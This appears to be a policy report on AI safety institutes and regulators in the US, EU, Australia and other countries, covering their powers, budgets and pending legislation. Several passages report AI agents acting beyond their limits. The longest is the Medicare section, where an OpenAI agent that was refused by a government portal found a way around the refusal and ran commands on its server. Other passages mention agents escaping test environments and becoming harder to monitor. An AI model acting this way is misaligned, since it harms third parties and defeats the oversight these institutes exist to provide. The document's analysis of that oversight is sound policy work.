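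In principle, CAISSI and the force could complement each other. CAISSI, a technical body, would test models, and the force, a political one, would decide what the government should do about the results. But if the force also decides which results CAISSI may publish, nobody outside the government can tell whether the force ignored a warning.

### What a standards agency offers a testing body

NIST gives the centre a technical reputation that a new office would take years to build. NIST staff write measurement methods that companies and governments use voluntarily, so they have long experience of persuading people without giving orders. Engineers at AI companies may also speak more freely to NIST because it doesn't license or fine those companies. The centre can draw on other teams at NIST. The October guidance builds on NIST's cybersecurity framework, and in July 2026 NIST started a programme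 that tests models on data hidden from developers, so they cannot prepare for the test.

Neutrality may matter most abroad. A foreign government that distrusts American policy might still accept a NIST measurement if it can inspect the method and repeat the test. The encryption competition earned that kind of trust by being open. CAISSI could publish its criteria and results even if it keeps its test questions secret. But according to NDTV, it had revealed little about how it evaluates models even before its reports stopped.

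Being part of NIST has not brought the centre enough money for a large programme of repeated tests. It also has no legal protection from politics. The commerce secretary can rename it, rewrite its mandate or close it, and the White House can evidently have its director removed. NIST's reputation for technical competence does not prevent any of this.

CAISSI's closeness to the White House is only part of the problem. Its new reporting line is also informal, so Congress cannot easily find out what the White House has asked for, and an acting head who also runs all of NIST is in a weak position to refuse. The British institute now sits in the prime minister's own office, but its place in the government is public and it has permanent directors. It still published striking results about two OpenAI models in December 2026.

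Car safety is regulated under a stronger arrangement. As the Associated Press points out, a federal agency crashes cars into walls, analyses the damage, shares the data with the public and sets national standards. CAISSI could have some of that agency's independence without the power to set binding rules. Congress could give its director a fixed term, require reasons for any dismissal, and set a deadline for publishing each result, with dangerous details and company secrets removed. A duty to publish would be especially useful because delaying an inconvenient report past the deadline would openly break the law.

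### What Congress may do

The Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026. They will have at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate from January, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Several bills about the centre or its work are pending, including the Senate's Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act.

The House bills come from a 269-page draft that Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released in June. The draft would have had the centre oversee the largest AI companies and given it $300 million over three years. Saxena says the sponsors split the draft into separate bills so that fewer committees would consider each one. The split also separated testing from regulation and left the centre, which would do the testing, with much less money.

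The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026) would authorise $20 million a year for the centre. Under the draft text of June 2026, the centre would stay in NIST and could hire up to 15 technical experts outside the normal pay rules. It could run classified tests and send its assessments directly to the National Security Council and the White House science office. It would have no power to regulate, and governments could not regulate companies using information those companies had given it.

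The draft does less for the centre's independence. The director "may" publish test results but does not have to, and has no fixed term or protection from dismissal. The whole section would expire after five years, so this law would not make the centre permanent. The draft is more generous to foreign partners than the Senate bill is. The centre could share information and exchange staff with similar institutes, except those in countries that US law treats as adversaries. The centre would need companies' consent to publish their information, but the draft does not clearly require consent to share it with, say, the British institute.

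The regulator's part is the FRONTIER Act. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists three Republican and three Democratic sponsors, who introduced it on 23 July. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security to write its rules. The duties increase with a developer's size:

| Developer | Threshold | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Has trained, or started training, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations | Publish a report on each new model; report critical safety incidents |
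| Large | Also more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years | Publish and follow a safety plan; pass an outside audit every year; report catastrophic risks, including from internal use |
| Very large | Also more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years | Let a licensed independent verifier assess its safety measures continuously |

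The act counts a risk as catastrophic if a model could materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident would have to involve help with a weapon, a serious crime or cyber-attack without human oversight, or a model escaping control. A verifier that found such a risk imminent would have 72 hours to refer it to the commerce secretary. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the secretary could then suspend a model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, with renewal only on a new finding. The company could challenge the order in court, and breaking it could cost up to $10 million per violation per day.

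These powers would largely answer the objection that voluntary testing changes nothing. They would also cover models that a company uses only internally, which worry the directors of the British institute. The act would be the federal government's only way to restrict a model over an imminent catastrophic risk, so a ban like the one on Anthropic's models in June would probably need written reasons and face review by a judge.

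However, the act would not solve the problem of political independence. The commerce secretary would choose the under secretary and issue the emergency orders, so an administration friendly to a company could decline to act, and a hostile one could act too readily. Court review would help only against overly hasty action. The outside verifiers offer some protection against inaction, since they would have to prove their independence from the AI industry to get a licence.

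The most disputed part of the act would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers in the areas the act covers. It is aimed at laws such as those in California and New York. Democrats had already objected to similar limits in the June draft. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that the leaders of a House Democratic commission on AI said the draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue". Parts of the industry dislike the auditing, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

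Trahan is now reworking the act and may go ahead without Obernolte. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that her version would override only state laws weaker than the federal one. It would also require more incident reporting, as well as disclosure and audits when AI systems help build their successors. These changes would probably win over more Democrats, but the bill could lose its Republican sponsors.

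She will need some Republican votes. Most bills need 60 votes to pass the Senate, four more than the Democrats will have. If Trump vetoed the bill, an override would take two-thirds of each chamber, or 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if everyone voted. A new House caucus on AI safety and innovation has members from both parties, but it began with only a little over two dozen.

Congress can do some things more easily. From January, Democratic committee chairs can summon officials and demand documents, and could ask who stopped the centre's reports and what the White House has asked the centre's staff to do. The two chambers also have to agree on government spending every year, and could use a spending bill to raise the centre's budget and require it to publish its results. Trump could veto that too, but he would risk shutting down part of the government over a very small item.

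## The European Union: an evaluator with legal powers

The European Union already has most of the powers that the FRONTIER Act would create in the United States. Since 2 August 2026 the EU AI Office has been able to demand documents about a general-purpose AI model and test the model even if its developer objects. The European Commission, which includes the office, can then order changes, take the model off the European market and fine the developer. By early December the Commission seemed to have used only the power to demand information, so most of the evidence about this design still comes from the legal texts.

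### Staff and outside experts

The office belongs to the Commission's technology department, under Commissioner Henna Virkkunen. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* reports that she told a member of the European Parliament that the office has more than 140 staff, with over 40 in the AI safety unit. Most of the unit's staff have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. The Next Web counted 36 people in the enforcing unit just before the powers took effect. By either count, the unit is less than half the size of UK AISI, and it has to enforce the law as well as test models. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* reports that the Commission is hiring. But the €46.5 million it had for setting up the office is far less than the British institute has received.

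The office's workload has grown too. According to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*, amendments that took effect in July made the office the only supervisor of AI products, such as chatbots, whose maker also built the underlying model. National authorities supervise most other AI systems.

The Commission appointed 60 independent experts to two-year terms on a scientific panel that advises the office (*AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, 2026). The panel can send the office a "qualified alert", a formal warning that a model may pose a risk across the EU. It can also ask the Commission to demand information from a developer.

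*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which sets out the procedure, lets European Commission officials choose outside evaluators to run the tests, whether from the panel, from a standing list or through public procurement. Officials must consider whether a candidate has had a contract with any developer in the previous 12 months. This protects independence but may rule out some of the best candidates, since private evaluators often gain experience by working for developers. The regulation has no separate route for national bodies such as France's institute, which would presumably have to meet the same conditions.

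The Commission is also building its own secure test environments and is in close contact with Anthropic and OpenAI about them, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026).

### The duties and the code of practice

Every provider of a general-purpose model must document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of the most advanced models must also assess and reduce "systemic" risks. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) lists these risks as help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons; cyber-attacks; harmful manipulation; loss of control; and threats to fundamental rights. The act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of the FRONTIER Act's threshold.

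These duties began in August 2025, a year before the Commission could enforce them (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). Models already on the market when the duties began have until August 2027 to comply. This extra time matters little for frontier models, which companies often replace within months.

A voluntary code of practice turns the duties into specific steps. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, and the safety chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. In 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral signed the code, and xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused, saying the code created legal uncertainty and included measures that went beyond the act.

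A company that does not sign the code must show that it complies in some other way. The Commission must take commitments under the code into account when it sets a fine, which presumably benefits companies that kept them. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* argues that the office's choices in its first months will shape whether developers treat the code as a serious framework or a gesture.

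### From a request to a fine

Suppose a company sells a model in Europe, and an agent running on it breaks into a hospital's computers while working for a customer. The office might first hold a "structured dialogue" with the company, though it does not have to.

Under *Article 91* in the European Commission's current text of the act, the Commission can demand the documents the company must keep and any other information it needs to check compliance. The request must state its legal basis, its purpose, a deadline and the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The company's lawyers may reply, but the company remains responsible for what they write.

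If the answers are insufficient, the office can evaluate the model under Article 92. It can also do so to investigate a systemic risk, for example after an alert from the scientific panel. It must first consult the AI Board, made up of member state representatives.

The testers can get much deeper access than a customer has. The Commission may demand the source code, the weights, the systems that host the model, and any access that the company's own employees have. It can also make the company stop logging the testers' activity, since the logs would reveal the test questions.

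If the evaluation raises "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk, *Article 93* allows the Commission to require the company to reduce that risk. In the hospital case, the Commission might require stronger monitoring of the agents. The company can also propose its own remedy, which the Commission can make binding before closing the case. This could work well when the company's engineers understand the fault better than the officials do.

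Under the same article, the Commission can restrict sales of the model, withdraw it or recall it, although nobody can recall every copy of an open-weight model. In an emergency, the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings, but only if there is initial evidence that the developer broke the act and a risk of serious damage. It might therefore be unable to use this emergency power against a dangerous model whose developer had followed every rule.

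Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a company that intentionally or negligently broke the act, gave false information, ignored a required measure or refused access to a model. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could pay up to €600 million. Companies get at least 21 days to respond to the Commission's preliminary findings, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

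The Commission does not have to go through every step. It could fine a company for ignoring the first request without testing its model.

### The first four months

The powers took effect just after OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had hacked other organisations. Officials said both companies had told the Commission before they told the public, The Indian Express reported in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*.

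Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as 29 August, but Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported the requests before then.

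One set of requests went to leading developers and covered security, outside testing and how they monitor models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data and had not joined informal talks with the office. The letters were titled "Simple request for information". According to Mondaq, companies do not have to answer a "simple" request about an AI product, but under Article 91 they must answer one about a general-purpose model.

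The leading developers replied, and the office was still analysing their answers in November, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). On 6 November it sent more questions to OpenAI and Anthropic. It asked how many incidents there had been, which had occurred in Europe, which models were responsible and what the companies had changed, DN's *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic* reports. The Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor, according to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026).

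Virkkunen said the companies had reported incidents, as the act requires, but the Commission still lacked a full picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She also said that companies sometimes do not know what their own agents are doing. Companies cannot report what they do not know, which is a good reason for the office to run its own tests.

It is also unclear whether the act covers these incidents. Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) reports that lawyers contest its reach, and Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of models that escape during testing. The doubt probably comes from Article 2, which exempts testing before a model reaches the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. An agent that breaks out of a simulation into a real company's network fits neither description well.

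The emergency procedure supports a broad reading of the act, because it allows the Commission to keep a model from reaching the market. Under a narrow reading, the office might be unable to act on models that companies use only internally.

Both news reports call the Commission's questions an investigation, but Virkkunen described investigations in November as a possible next step. There is no sign that the office has evaluated a model under Article 92, or that the Commission has restricted one or fined anyone under these powers. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell urged EU leaders to use the full range of powers. They also wanted the EU to be able to verify what developers declare about their models, such as computing power used and test results.

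### Whether legal power secures access

UK AISI, which has no legal powers, had tested Anthropic's Mythos model by April 2026. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the EU spent months asking for access before Anthropic agreed in June. The company offered ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, access to the model. In September, Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026) reported that the EU now had access.

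The comparison is a little unfair to the AI Office, because its powers began only in August. Until then both the EU and Britain depended on goodwill, and Britain had more of it after two years of working with the developers. A better test will be a formal demand that a developer wants to refuse. A fine might persuade the developer to comply, but legal argument could also take months, and the developer might replace the model before the testers get it.

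Legal powers may also make companies more guarded, as opponents of giving them to the British institute fear. Mätzler describes the office's supervision before August as "very cooperative", but an incomplete answer can now lead to a fine. Nobody has shown, however, that OpenAI or Anthropic now tell the Commission less. Some companies told it very little even when supervision was informal, and the more than 30 that received the copyright requests had not joined the talks at all.

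The office seems to want more than formal access. In the European Commission's *Call for participants*, it invited experts to a workshop on "embedded evaluations". If this means placing testers inside a company, the law could give them access, but they would still need engineers willing to explain how the systems work.

The Commission says the rules are good for business as well as safety. Virkkunen said the most advanced models "create risks on an entirely new scale", and in September a spokesperson said it was high time developers got those models under control. According to a Financial Times report that Uuk summarises, the Commission also warns that fierce competition is leading developers to release powerful models without enough safety testing, which is the second premise of the race argument. The EU is pursuing global rules through the G7, the G20 and the United Nations.

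OpenAI and Anthropic signed the code and answered the Commission's questions. Google also signed, but warned that the act and the code could slow AI development in Europe. Meta, whose complaints were mostly about the code, refused to sign it but is still bound by the act.

The US government is more hostile. Stan reports that President Trump threatened tariffs after the Commission fined Google €890 million in July under a different law. A large fine on an American AI developer could therefore cost European exporters much more than it cost the developer. The Commission also conducts the EU's trade negotiations, so it may hesitate to use its strongest powers even when its testers find a serious fault. A voluntary institute avoids that kind of dispute because it cannot fine anyone.

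### Sharing with institutes outside the EU

The Commission's power to fine makes cooperation with American testers more awkward. If CAISI told the AI Office about a flaw in an OpenAI model, it might help the Commission fine an American company, even though the American centre is also supposed to resist burdensome foreign regulation. The risk for the British institute is that developers who give it models voluntarily will become more cautious if they think its findings will reach a regulator.

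The July procedure adds to these worries because a foreign institute can't be sure that a confidential report will stay confidential. Anyone who voluntarily gives the Commission a document for formal proceedings accepts that the accused company may get access to it. The Commission can remove business secrets from the company's copy and show the full version only to named outside lawyers and experts. It can also withhold its correspondence with other authorities, but it may disclose whatever it needs to prove an infringement.

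The AI Office must protect what it learns from companies. The European Commission's *Recital 167* describes a general duty to safeguard trade secrets, intellectual property, and public and national security interests, but it concerns cooperation among EU and national authorities and sets no terms for institutes outside the EU. Article 78 is the act's main confidentiality rule, and the office could send a company's source code or unpublished test records abroad only as far as that rule permits.

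The office's own test methods and scoring criteria are presumably easier to share. Foreign institutes might benefit even more from what the office learns from incident reports, which developers must send to it but not to most other testers. The office could leave company names out of a summary and still show the British or Japanese institute how an agent escaped and which safeguards failed.

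## Seven smaller institutes: Japan, South Korea, Singapore, France, India, Canada and Australia

People in Japan, South Korea, Singapore, France, India, Canada and Australia mostly use AI models built in the United States or China. None of these countries' institutes can order a foreign developer to hand over a model, though France benefits from the EU AI Office's powers. The institutes mainly test models that are already on sale, so the public may be using a model before testers find a fault in it. To be worth its cost, each institute has to offer something else, such as tests in the local language or advice that helps its government understand foreign test results.

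The seven institutes compare like this:

| Country | Start | Host | Known budget | Known staff | Legal basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | February 2024 | Information-technology Promotion Agency | Unclear in 2024 | About 23 at first | Government decision |
| South Korea | November 2024 | Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute | 10 to 20 billion won a year, as planned | At least 30, as planned | AI Basic Act, since January 2026 |
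| Singapore | May 2024, from a 2022 centre | Nanyang Technological University | S$10 million a year | Unclear | Government decision |
| France | January 2025 | Several existing public bodies | Unclear in 2024 | Drawn from those bodies | Government decision |
| India | Announced January 2025 | IndiaAI Mission, with universities and companies | 200 million rupees at first | Unclear | Government decision |
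| Canada | November 2024 | Federal innovation ministry | C$50 million over five years | Unclear | Government decision |
| Australia | Announced November 2025 | Federal industry department | A$29.9 million over four years | Unclear | Government decision |

### Institutes inside an existing organisation

Japan put its institute in a public agency that already worked on software and cybersecurity. A council and a steering committee oversee a secretariat of six teams, an elaborate structure for about 23 people. *The global AI safety institute network, explained*, a 2024 comparison by the think tank Centre for Future Generations, says the institute works mainly on how to design and carry out evaluations and on possible standards. In September 2024 the institute published guides on what a safety evaluation should cover and how to run red teaming. Such guides are useful in a country that imports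 its models, because a Japanese bank or hospital can apply them to any product it buys without asking the developer.

South Korea placed its institute in a state research laboratory. The planned budget was roughly US$7 million to US$14 million a year, about as much as the American centre gets. When it opened, the institute formed a consortium with about two dozen Korean companies, universities and research bodies. It is the only one of the seven with a clear basis in a national statute. Article 12 of the AI Basic Act allows the science minister to run an AI safety research institute, but does not require it, and lists the institute's tasks, which include analysing risks and developing evaluation methods. The law makes the institute harder to abolish quietly, but Article 12 gives it no right to demand a model, so it still depends on companies' goodwill for access.

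Singapore's institute began in June 2022 as the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University, with a grant of S$50 million, and the government made it the country's AI safety institute in May 2024. It works on testing, safer model design, and methods for tracing where AI-generated content came from. Although a university hosts it, the institute works with the Infocomm Media Development Authority, the government agency for the digital industry. The Centre for Future Generations noted that Singapore had already red-teamed a frontier model by 2024, when many other institutes were still hiring. It also warned that Singapore's wider remit means balancing safety against promoting AI use.

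### Networks of existing bodies

France created its National Institute for AI Evaluation and Security (INESIA) on 31 January 2025 without setting up a new organisation. The institute links the national cybersecurity agency, the computer science institute Inria, the national testing laboratory LNE and a government team that analyses online platforms. The prime minister's defence and security secretariat and the economy ministry steer INESIA jointly. Inria and LNE had already started an AI evaluation centre in July 2024, which was to develop new tests and run a recurring evaluation campaign. INESIA has since taken part in the Network's joint tests.

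This arrangement is cheap and gives France expertise that a new office would need years to recruit. But each member has its own budget and priorities, so an urgent test of a new model has to compete with the laboratories' other work. France also has its own AI developer, Mistral, which a national body may find harder to criticise than a foreign company.

India's plan is looser still, with universities and companies carrying out projects for a small centre in a "hub and spoke" arrangement. Ashwini Vaishnaw, the IT minister, announced the institute on 30 January 2025. Before that, his ministry consulted the Indian Institutes of Technology and companies including Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, and moved the focus from regulation to standards and identifying risks. The research is meant to use Indian datasets and reflect the country's many languages and social conditions. The initial 200 million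 rupees (a little over US$2 million) comes from the safety part of the IndiaAI Mission, the government's AI programme.

India's institute is working as a research programme, but there is little sign that it tests frontier models. The IndiaAI Mission chose eight research projects in 2024, before the institute existed, on subjects such as bias and ways to make a model forget something it has learned. India is not on the usual lists of the Network's members.

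### Institutes inside a ministry

Canada's institute is part of Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, the industry ministry, and its research partner is the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), which funds academics. Officials can advise ministers directly, while researchers outside government choose their own methods and publish under their own names. The institute's funding is small but runs for five years, so it is more certain than that of the American centre, which has an annual budget. In May 2026 Canada signed an agreement to share testing methods and expertise with Australia, whose institute is also in a ministry.

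Australia supported the plan for the Network in Seoul in May 2024 but did not announce an institute for another 18 months. In 2025 the policy group Good Ancestors told the government that the lack of an institute was limiting the country's understanding of how AI helps cyber-attackers, even though Australia had collaborated on some of the Network's work.

In *Establishment of Australian AI Safety Institute* (2025), industry minister Tim Ayres and Andrew Charlton, his assistant minister for the digital economy, said that the institute would assess AI systems, publish research and advise on changes to the law. They also promised it the "capability to ensure AI companies are compliant with Australian law". The government did not explain how the institute would do this, as iTnews pointed out in *Labor bets on agency to monitor AI companies*. But in the job advertisement for the institute's first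 head, the Department of Industry, Science and Resources described it as "not a regulator" and "not a statutory body".

The government had meanwhile dropped plans for an AI act, an independent regulator and compulsory rules for risky uses of AI. *Meet the philosopher tasked with keeping Australians safe from AI*, an article in the journalist's newsletter webcam, described the resulting body as having "no real powers" and a fairly modest budget. The philosopher is Kate Conroy, who came from the Royal Australian Air Force, where she led work on responsible AI.

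The institute had A$3.5 million for its first financial year, according to AAP's *AI on a budget*. A budget table in the Parliament of Australia's *Table Request from Canavan to Secretary DISR* shows ongoing funding of A$7.9 million a year from 2029–30. Pearls and Irritations' *Supercharging our AI Safety Institute now could make all the difference*, an article by a member of parliament, puts the British institute's funding at 16 times that of the Australian institute. The MP argues that Britain could test Anthropic's Mythos model and Australia could not because of this difference in funding.

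Money probably helped, since a developer has little reason to give an early model to testers who lack the staff to examine it. But money doesn't guarantee access. In September 2026, Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from every organisation outside the United States, including the well-funded British institute, ITPro reports.

The Australian institute had started work by mid-2026. In *AI Safety Forum*, a speech in Sydney, Charlton said that it had begun testing frontier models with technical partners in its first month, and that its staff included people from UK AISI and Google DeepMind. He also described two research projects. One, with the non-profit Gradient Institute, studies what happens when many AI agents interact. A false statement or a malicious instruction can spread from agent to agent even when each agent follows its rules. The other, led by the national science agency CSIRO with British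 partners, studies how people can check the work of increasingly autonomous systems.

Australia also signed a memorandum with Britain in May. The two institutes agreed to share what they learn about AI capabilities and to research new risks together. The UK Government's *UK and Australia pact on fast moving AI security risks* also mentions possible staff exchanges. A new institute may gain more from having staff work beside British testers for a few months than from another research grant.

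### The Medicare breach

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website. This may have been the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government site, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

OpenAI had asked the agent, an internal model without the usual safeguards of a public one, to research medical spending. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a federal statistics agency. Early on 19 June, Australian time, it turned to a portal where researchers look up totals for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses almost 100 pages of emails and texts tabled in parliament to reconstruct what happened next.

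The agent found that it could send commands to the server through the portal's public interface, with no account or password. It read parts of the internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file. The data it reached were aggregate health statistics, and OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records or left itself a way back in.

The harm was small. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, called the impact "relatively minor", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. But when the portal refused the agent's requests, the agent looked for a way around the refusal, and the same behaviour could do serious damage on a more important system. Marles also said that the agent's contact with the Institute of Health and Welfare had been "entirely normal". That is hard to accept, because the tabled documents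 record the agent's attempt to get non-public data there.

The Australian government learned of the breach very slowly:

| Period in 2026 | Length | What was happening |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June to 12 August | Up to 54 days | Neither OpenAI nor the government had noticed |
| 12 August to 10 September | At least 29 days | OpenAI knew but had not told the government |
| 10 to 19 September | 9 days | Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, had OpenAI's email, but the AI Safety Institute did not know |

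OpenAI found the breach while reviewing billions of past training and evaluation runs, and emailed a public address for reporting security weaknesses. Staff saw the message almost 36 hours later, during a daily check of the inbox, and confirmed the weakness on 15 September. The prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator learned of the breach at the same time as the institute, nine days after the email. Marles had met Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, about a week before the email.

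Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach on 24 September, and OpenAI apologised four days later in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). Altman declined to appear before a parliamentary committee in Sydney, but the company's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, did so on 6 October. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) reports that Kwon opened with another apology and promised that the company would notify victims immediately in future.

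Kwon said OpenAI had waited because it wanted to understand the facts first. He called the breach "not super-sophisticated" and agreed that it might never have been discovered without the company's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. By then OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents. Its review of past runs was costing more than US$500,000 a day, a rate that would use up the Australian institute's four-year budget in about six weeks.

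### What the Australian institute could do about it

The institute could not have caught the agent beforehand, and a bigger budget would not have helped. OpenAI had not released the model, and the breach happened during the company's own training and evaluation. Even a country with an access agreement would normally see a model later than that.

The institute was also not responsible for monitoring government networks. The Australian Signals Directorate, the electronic intelligence and cybersecurity agency, took on the forensic work after the breach. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Keep Australians safe*, part of the national AI plan of December 2025, had left major AI incidents to the government's existing crisis procedures. This division of work is sensible, but someone has to recognise that an AI company's email about a "security vulnerability" concerns a model that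 acted outside its limits. The institute could have explained this on the first day if anyone had asked.

After the disclosure, the institute and other bodies carried out a rapid review with the prime minister's department, according to *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) from Bot Mutiny, a blog that tracks such incidents. On 10 November the government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations, including one to consider compulsory, time-limited reporting of AI incidents. It published the recommendations but not the findings, so outsiders can't judge whether the institute's advice was good or whether ministers followed it.

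Such a duty might have cut most of the 29 days during which OpenAI knew of the breach, but it could not have shortened the 54 days before that, when nobody had noticed it. The last nine days of delay were the Australian government's fault. A clear address for reporting AI incidents and a rule to copy in the institute would probably do more than a law to shorten that part of the delay.

Australia's legal position was also weak. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that the agent had broken no current law and the federal police had opened no investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. OpenAI and Anthropic told the committee that they would welcome compulsory reporting and admitted that they now decide for themselves whether to report, according to ČT24's *Austrálie zpřísní dohled nad umělou inteligencí, reaguje na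 incident spojený s OpenAI*.

The government now plans to create the regulator it had earlier decided against. In July, Albanese, Ayres and Charlton promised national AI standards in *AI in Australia's interests*, and the November announcement added compulsory safety rules for frontier developers. A company operating in Australia would have to secure its models during development, manage serious risks, allow independent evaluation and report incidents quickly. The law firm Piper Alderman notes in *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) that the government has not yet said which companies the rules would cover, when they would start or how large the penalties would be. The bill is due in parliament in 2027.

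Under this plan the regulator would enforce the rules and the institute would supply technical expertise. Some people want Britain's institute kept out of enforcement in the same way. But it is unclear who would run the tests. Piper Alderman describes the institute as the source of expertise, while HeadTopics reports that the regulator would evaluate models itself. If both run tests, Australia will need two teams of people who are hard to hire, and so far it has funded only one small team.

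In October the Labor chair and Liberal deputy chair of Parliament's committee asked the government for independent audits of leading AI companies. They also proposed requiring any company that trains frontier models in Australia to give the Signals Directorate early access to new ones, according to UA.News' *Australian committee recommends oversight of AI companies*. Companies looking for places to build data centres might accept such a condition. It would not cover companies that train their models elsewhere, as OpenAI presumably did with the agent that broke into the Medicare portal. Early access would also go to an intelligence agency, so the safety institute would see the models only if the two worked closely together.

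### What an importing country gets for its money

Testing a model after its worldwide release can still inform many decisions, such as whether a hospital should buy it or a ministry should let it answer letters about benefits. A government can refuse to buy a model even when it cannot keep it off the market. The most direct objection to these institutes is that they come too late. The commentary site hey.paris argues that testing after release is "less prevention than documentation", which is true of the release itself.

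For those decisions, a foreign test may leave out what matters most. The same site lists questions that no Australian institution could answer when the government announced the institute, including how well AI systems in public services handle Indigenous names and regional accents. A tester in London is unlikely to check that. Safeguards may also be weaker in languages that developers train and test on less, so Japan, India and South Korea have reason to test models that Britain has already examined. Singapore has led joint tests in several languages to check for this.

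Repeating general tests is harder to defend, since Araujo and colleagues expected diminishing returns, though occasionally checking a British result may be worthwhile. Institutes can also save work by sharing tools. Britain released its testing software, Inspect, for free in May 2024, and it comes with more than 100 ready-made evaluations. A small institute can spend its money on adding tasks in its own language instead of rebuilding the software.

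Developers are also unlikely to give seven more governments a model in the weeks before release, because each extra tester takes engineers' time and adds a risk of leaks. Some companies told the Centre for Future Generations that they worked with the British institute because its work was the best, rather than because it was first. A small institute that asks every developer for early access may therefore get little. It has a better chance if it is the best in the world at one thing, such as finding faults in a model's Korean or testing AI in health services, and companies or larger institutes come to it for that.

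Governments also benefit, less visibly, from having staff who understand the subject. When Britain or the EU sends a warning about a model, someone has to work out within days which hospitals and ministries are exposed. That depends more on a few good people with the right contacts than on a large laboratory. In *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese's AI safeguards push* (The Straits Times, 2026), Rebecca Johnson, an evaluation expert at the University of Sydney, said that tests should look at how an agent reaches its goal as well as whether it does. An official who had read that advice before June might have understood OpenAI's email sooner.

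Charlton adapts the race argument to countries that import AI. In his speech he said that no country would win the AI race with technology its own citizens did not trust, so safety helps adoption. In an August poll cited by The Straits Times, 44% of Australians saw AI as a risk and 17% as an opportunity. But nobody has shown that a safety institute raises trust, and one that publishes honest results might lower it, at least at first. The better argument for the institute is that people should trust AI systems only where they work, and they need someone without a product to sell to tell them where that is.

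### One shared body instead of several small ones

Small states could put their money into a common institute. The known budgets of the South Korean, Singaporean, Canadian, Australian and Indian institutes total roughly US$30 million to US$40 million a year, even if India spends its whole initial allotment in one year. That is less than half of what Britain spends. With the money split five ways, each institute struggles to run an expert red-teaming exercise or a human uplift study. A common institute could afford both and make one request to each developer instead of five.

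The EU AI Office already works a little like this, since 27 countries rely on one team to supervise frontier models. The Centre for Future Generations suggested going further and creating a European research body modelled on CERN, the physics laboratory. The new body would take over the testing and leave enforcement to the office.

A shared body would have problems of its own. Its members would have to agree on where to put it, whom to hire and which risks to study first, and a government might refuse to share secret information about its weaknesses with all the others. American officials who hesitate to let one ally test a new model are unlikely to be quicker to let five test it through a shared office. The shared body would also be far from the people who need its advice, so an email sent to a Medicare inbox, which was late reaching the institute in Canberra, would have taken even longer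 to reach a shared office.

This suggests splitting the work. Countries could jointly fund the expensive tests of general capabilities, or help fund the British institute in return for its results, and each keep a small national team for local languages, public services and emergencies. Australia's agreements with Britain and Canada are a step in that direction, though none of the three countries shares control of its testing budget. Countries can combine political pressure more easily than money. In September 2026 Australia and Singapore joined more than 20 other countries in backing a call from the leaders of Finland and Norway for control of frontier models.

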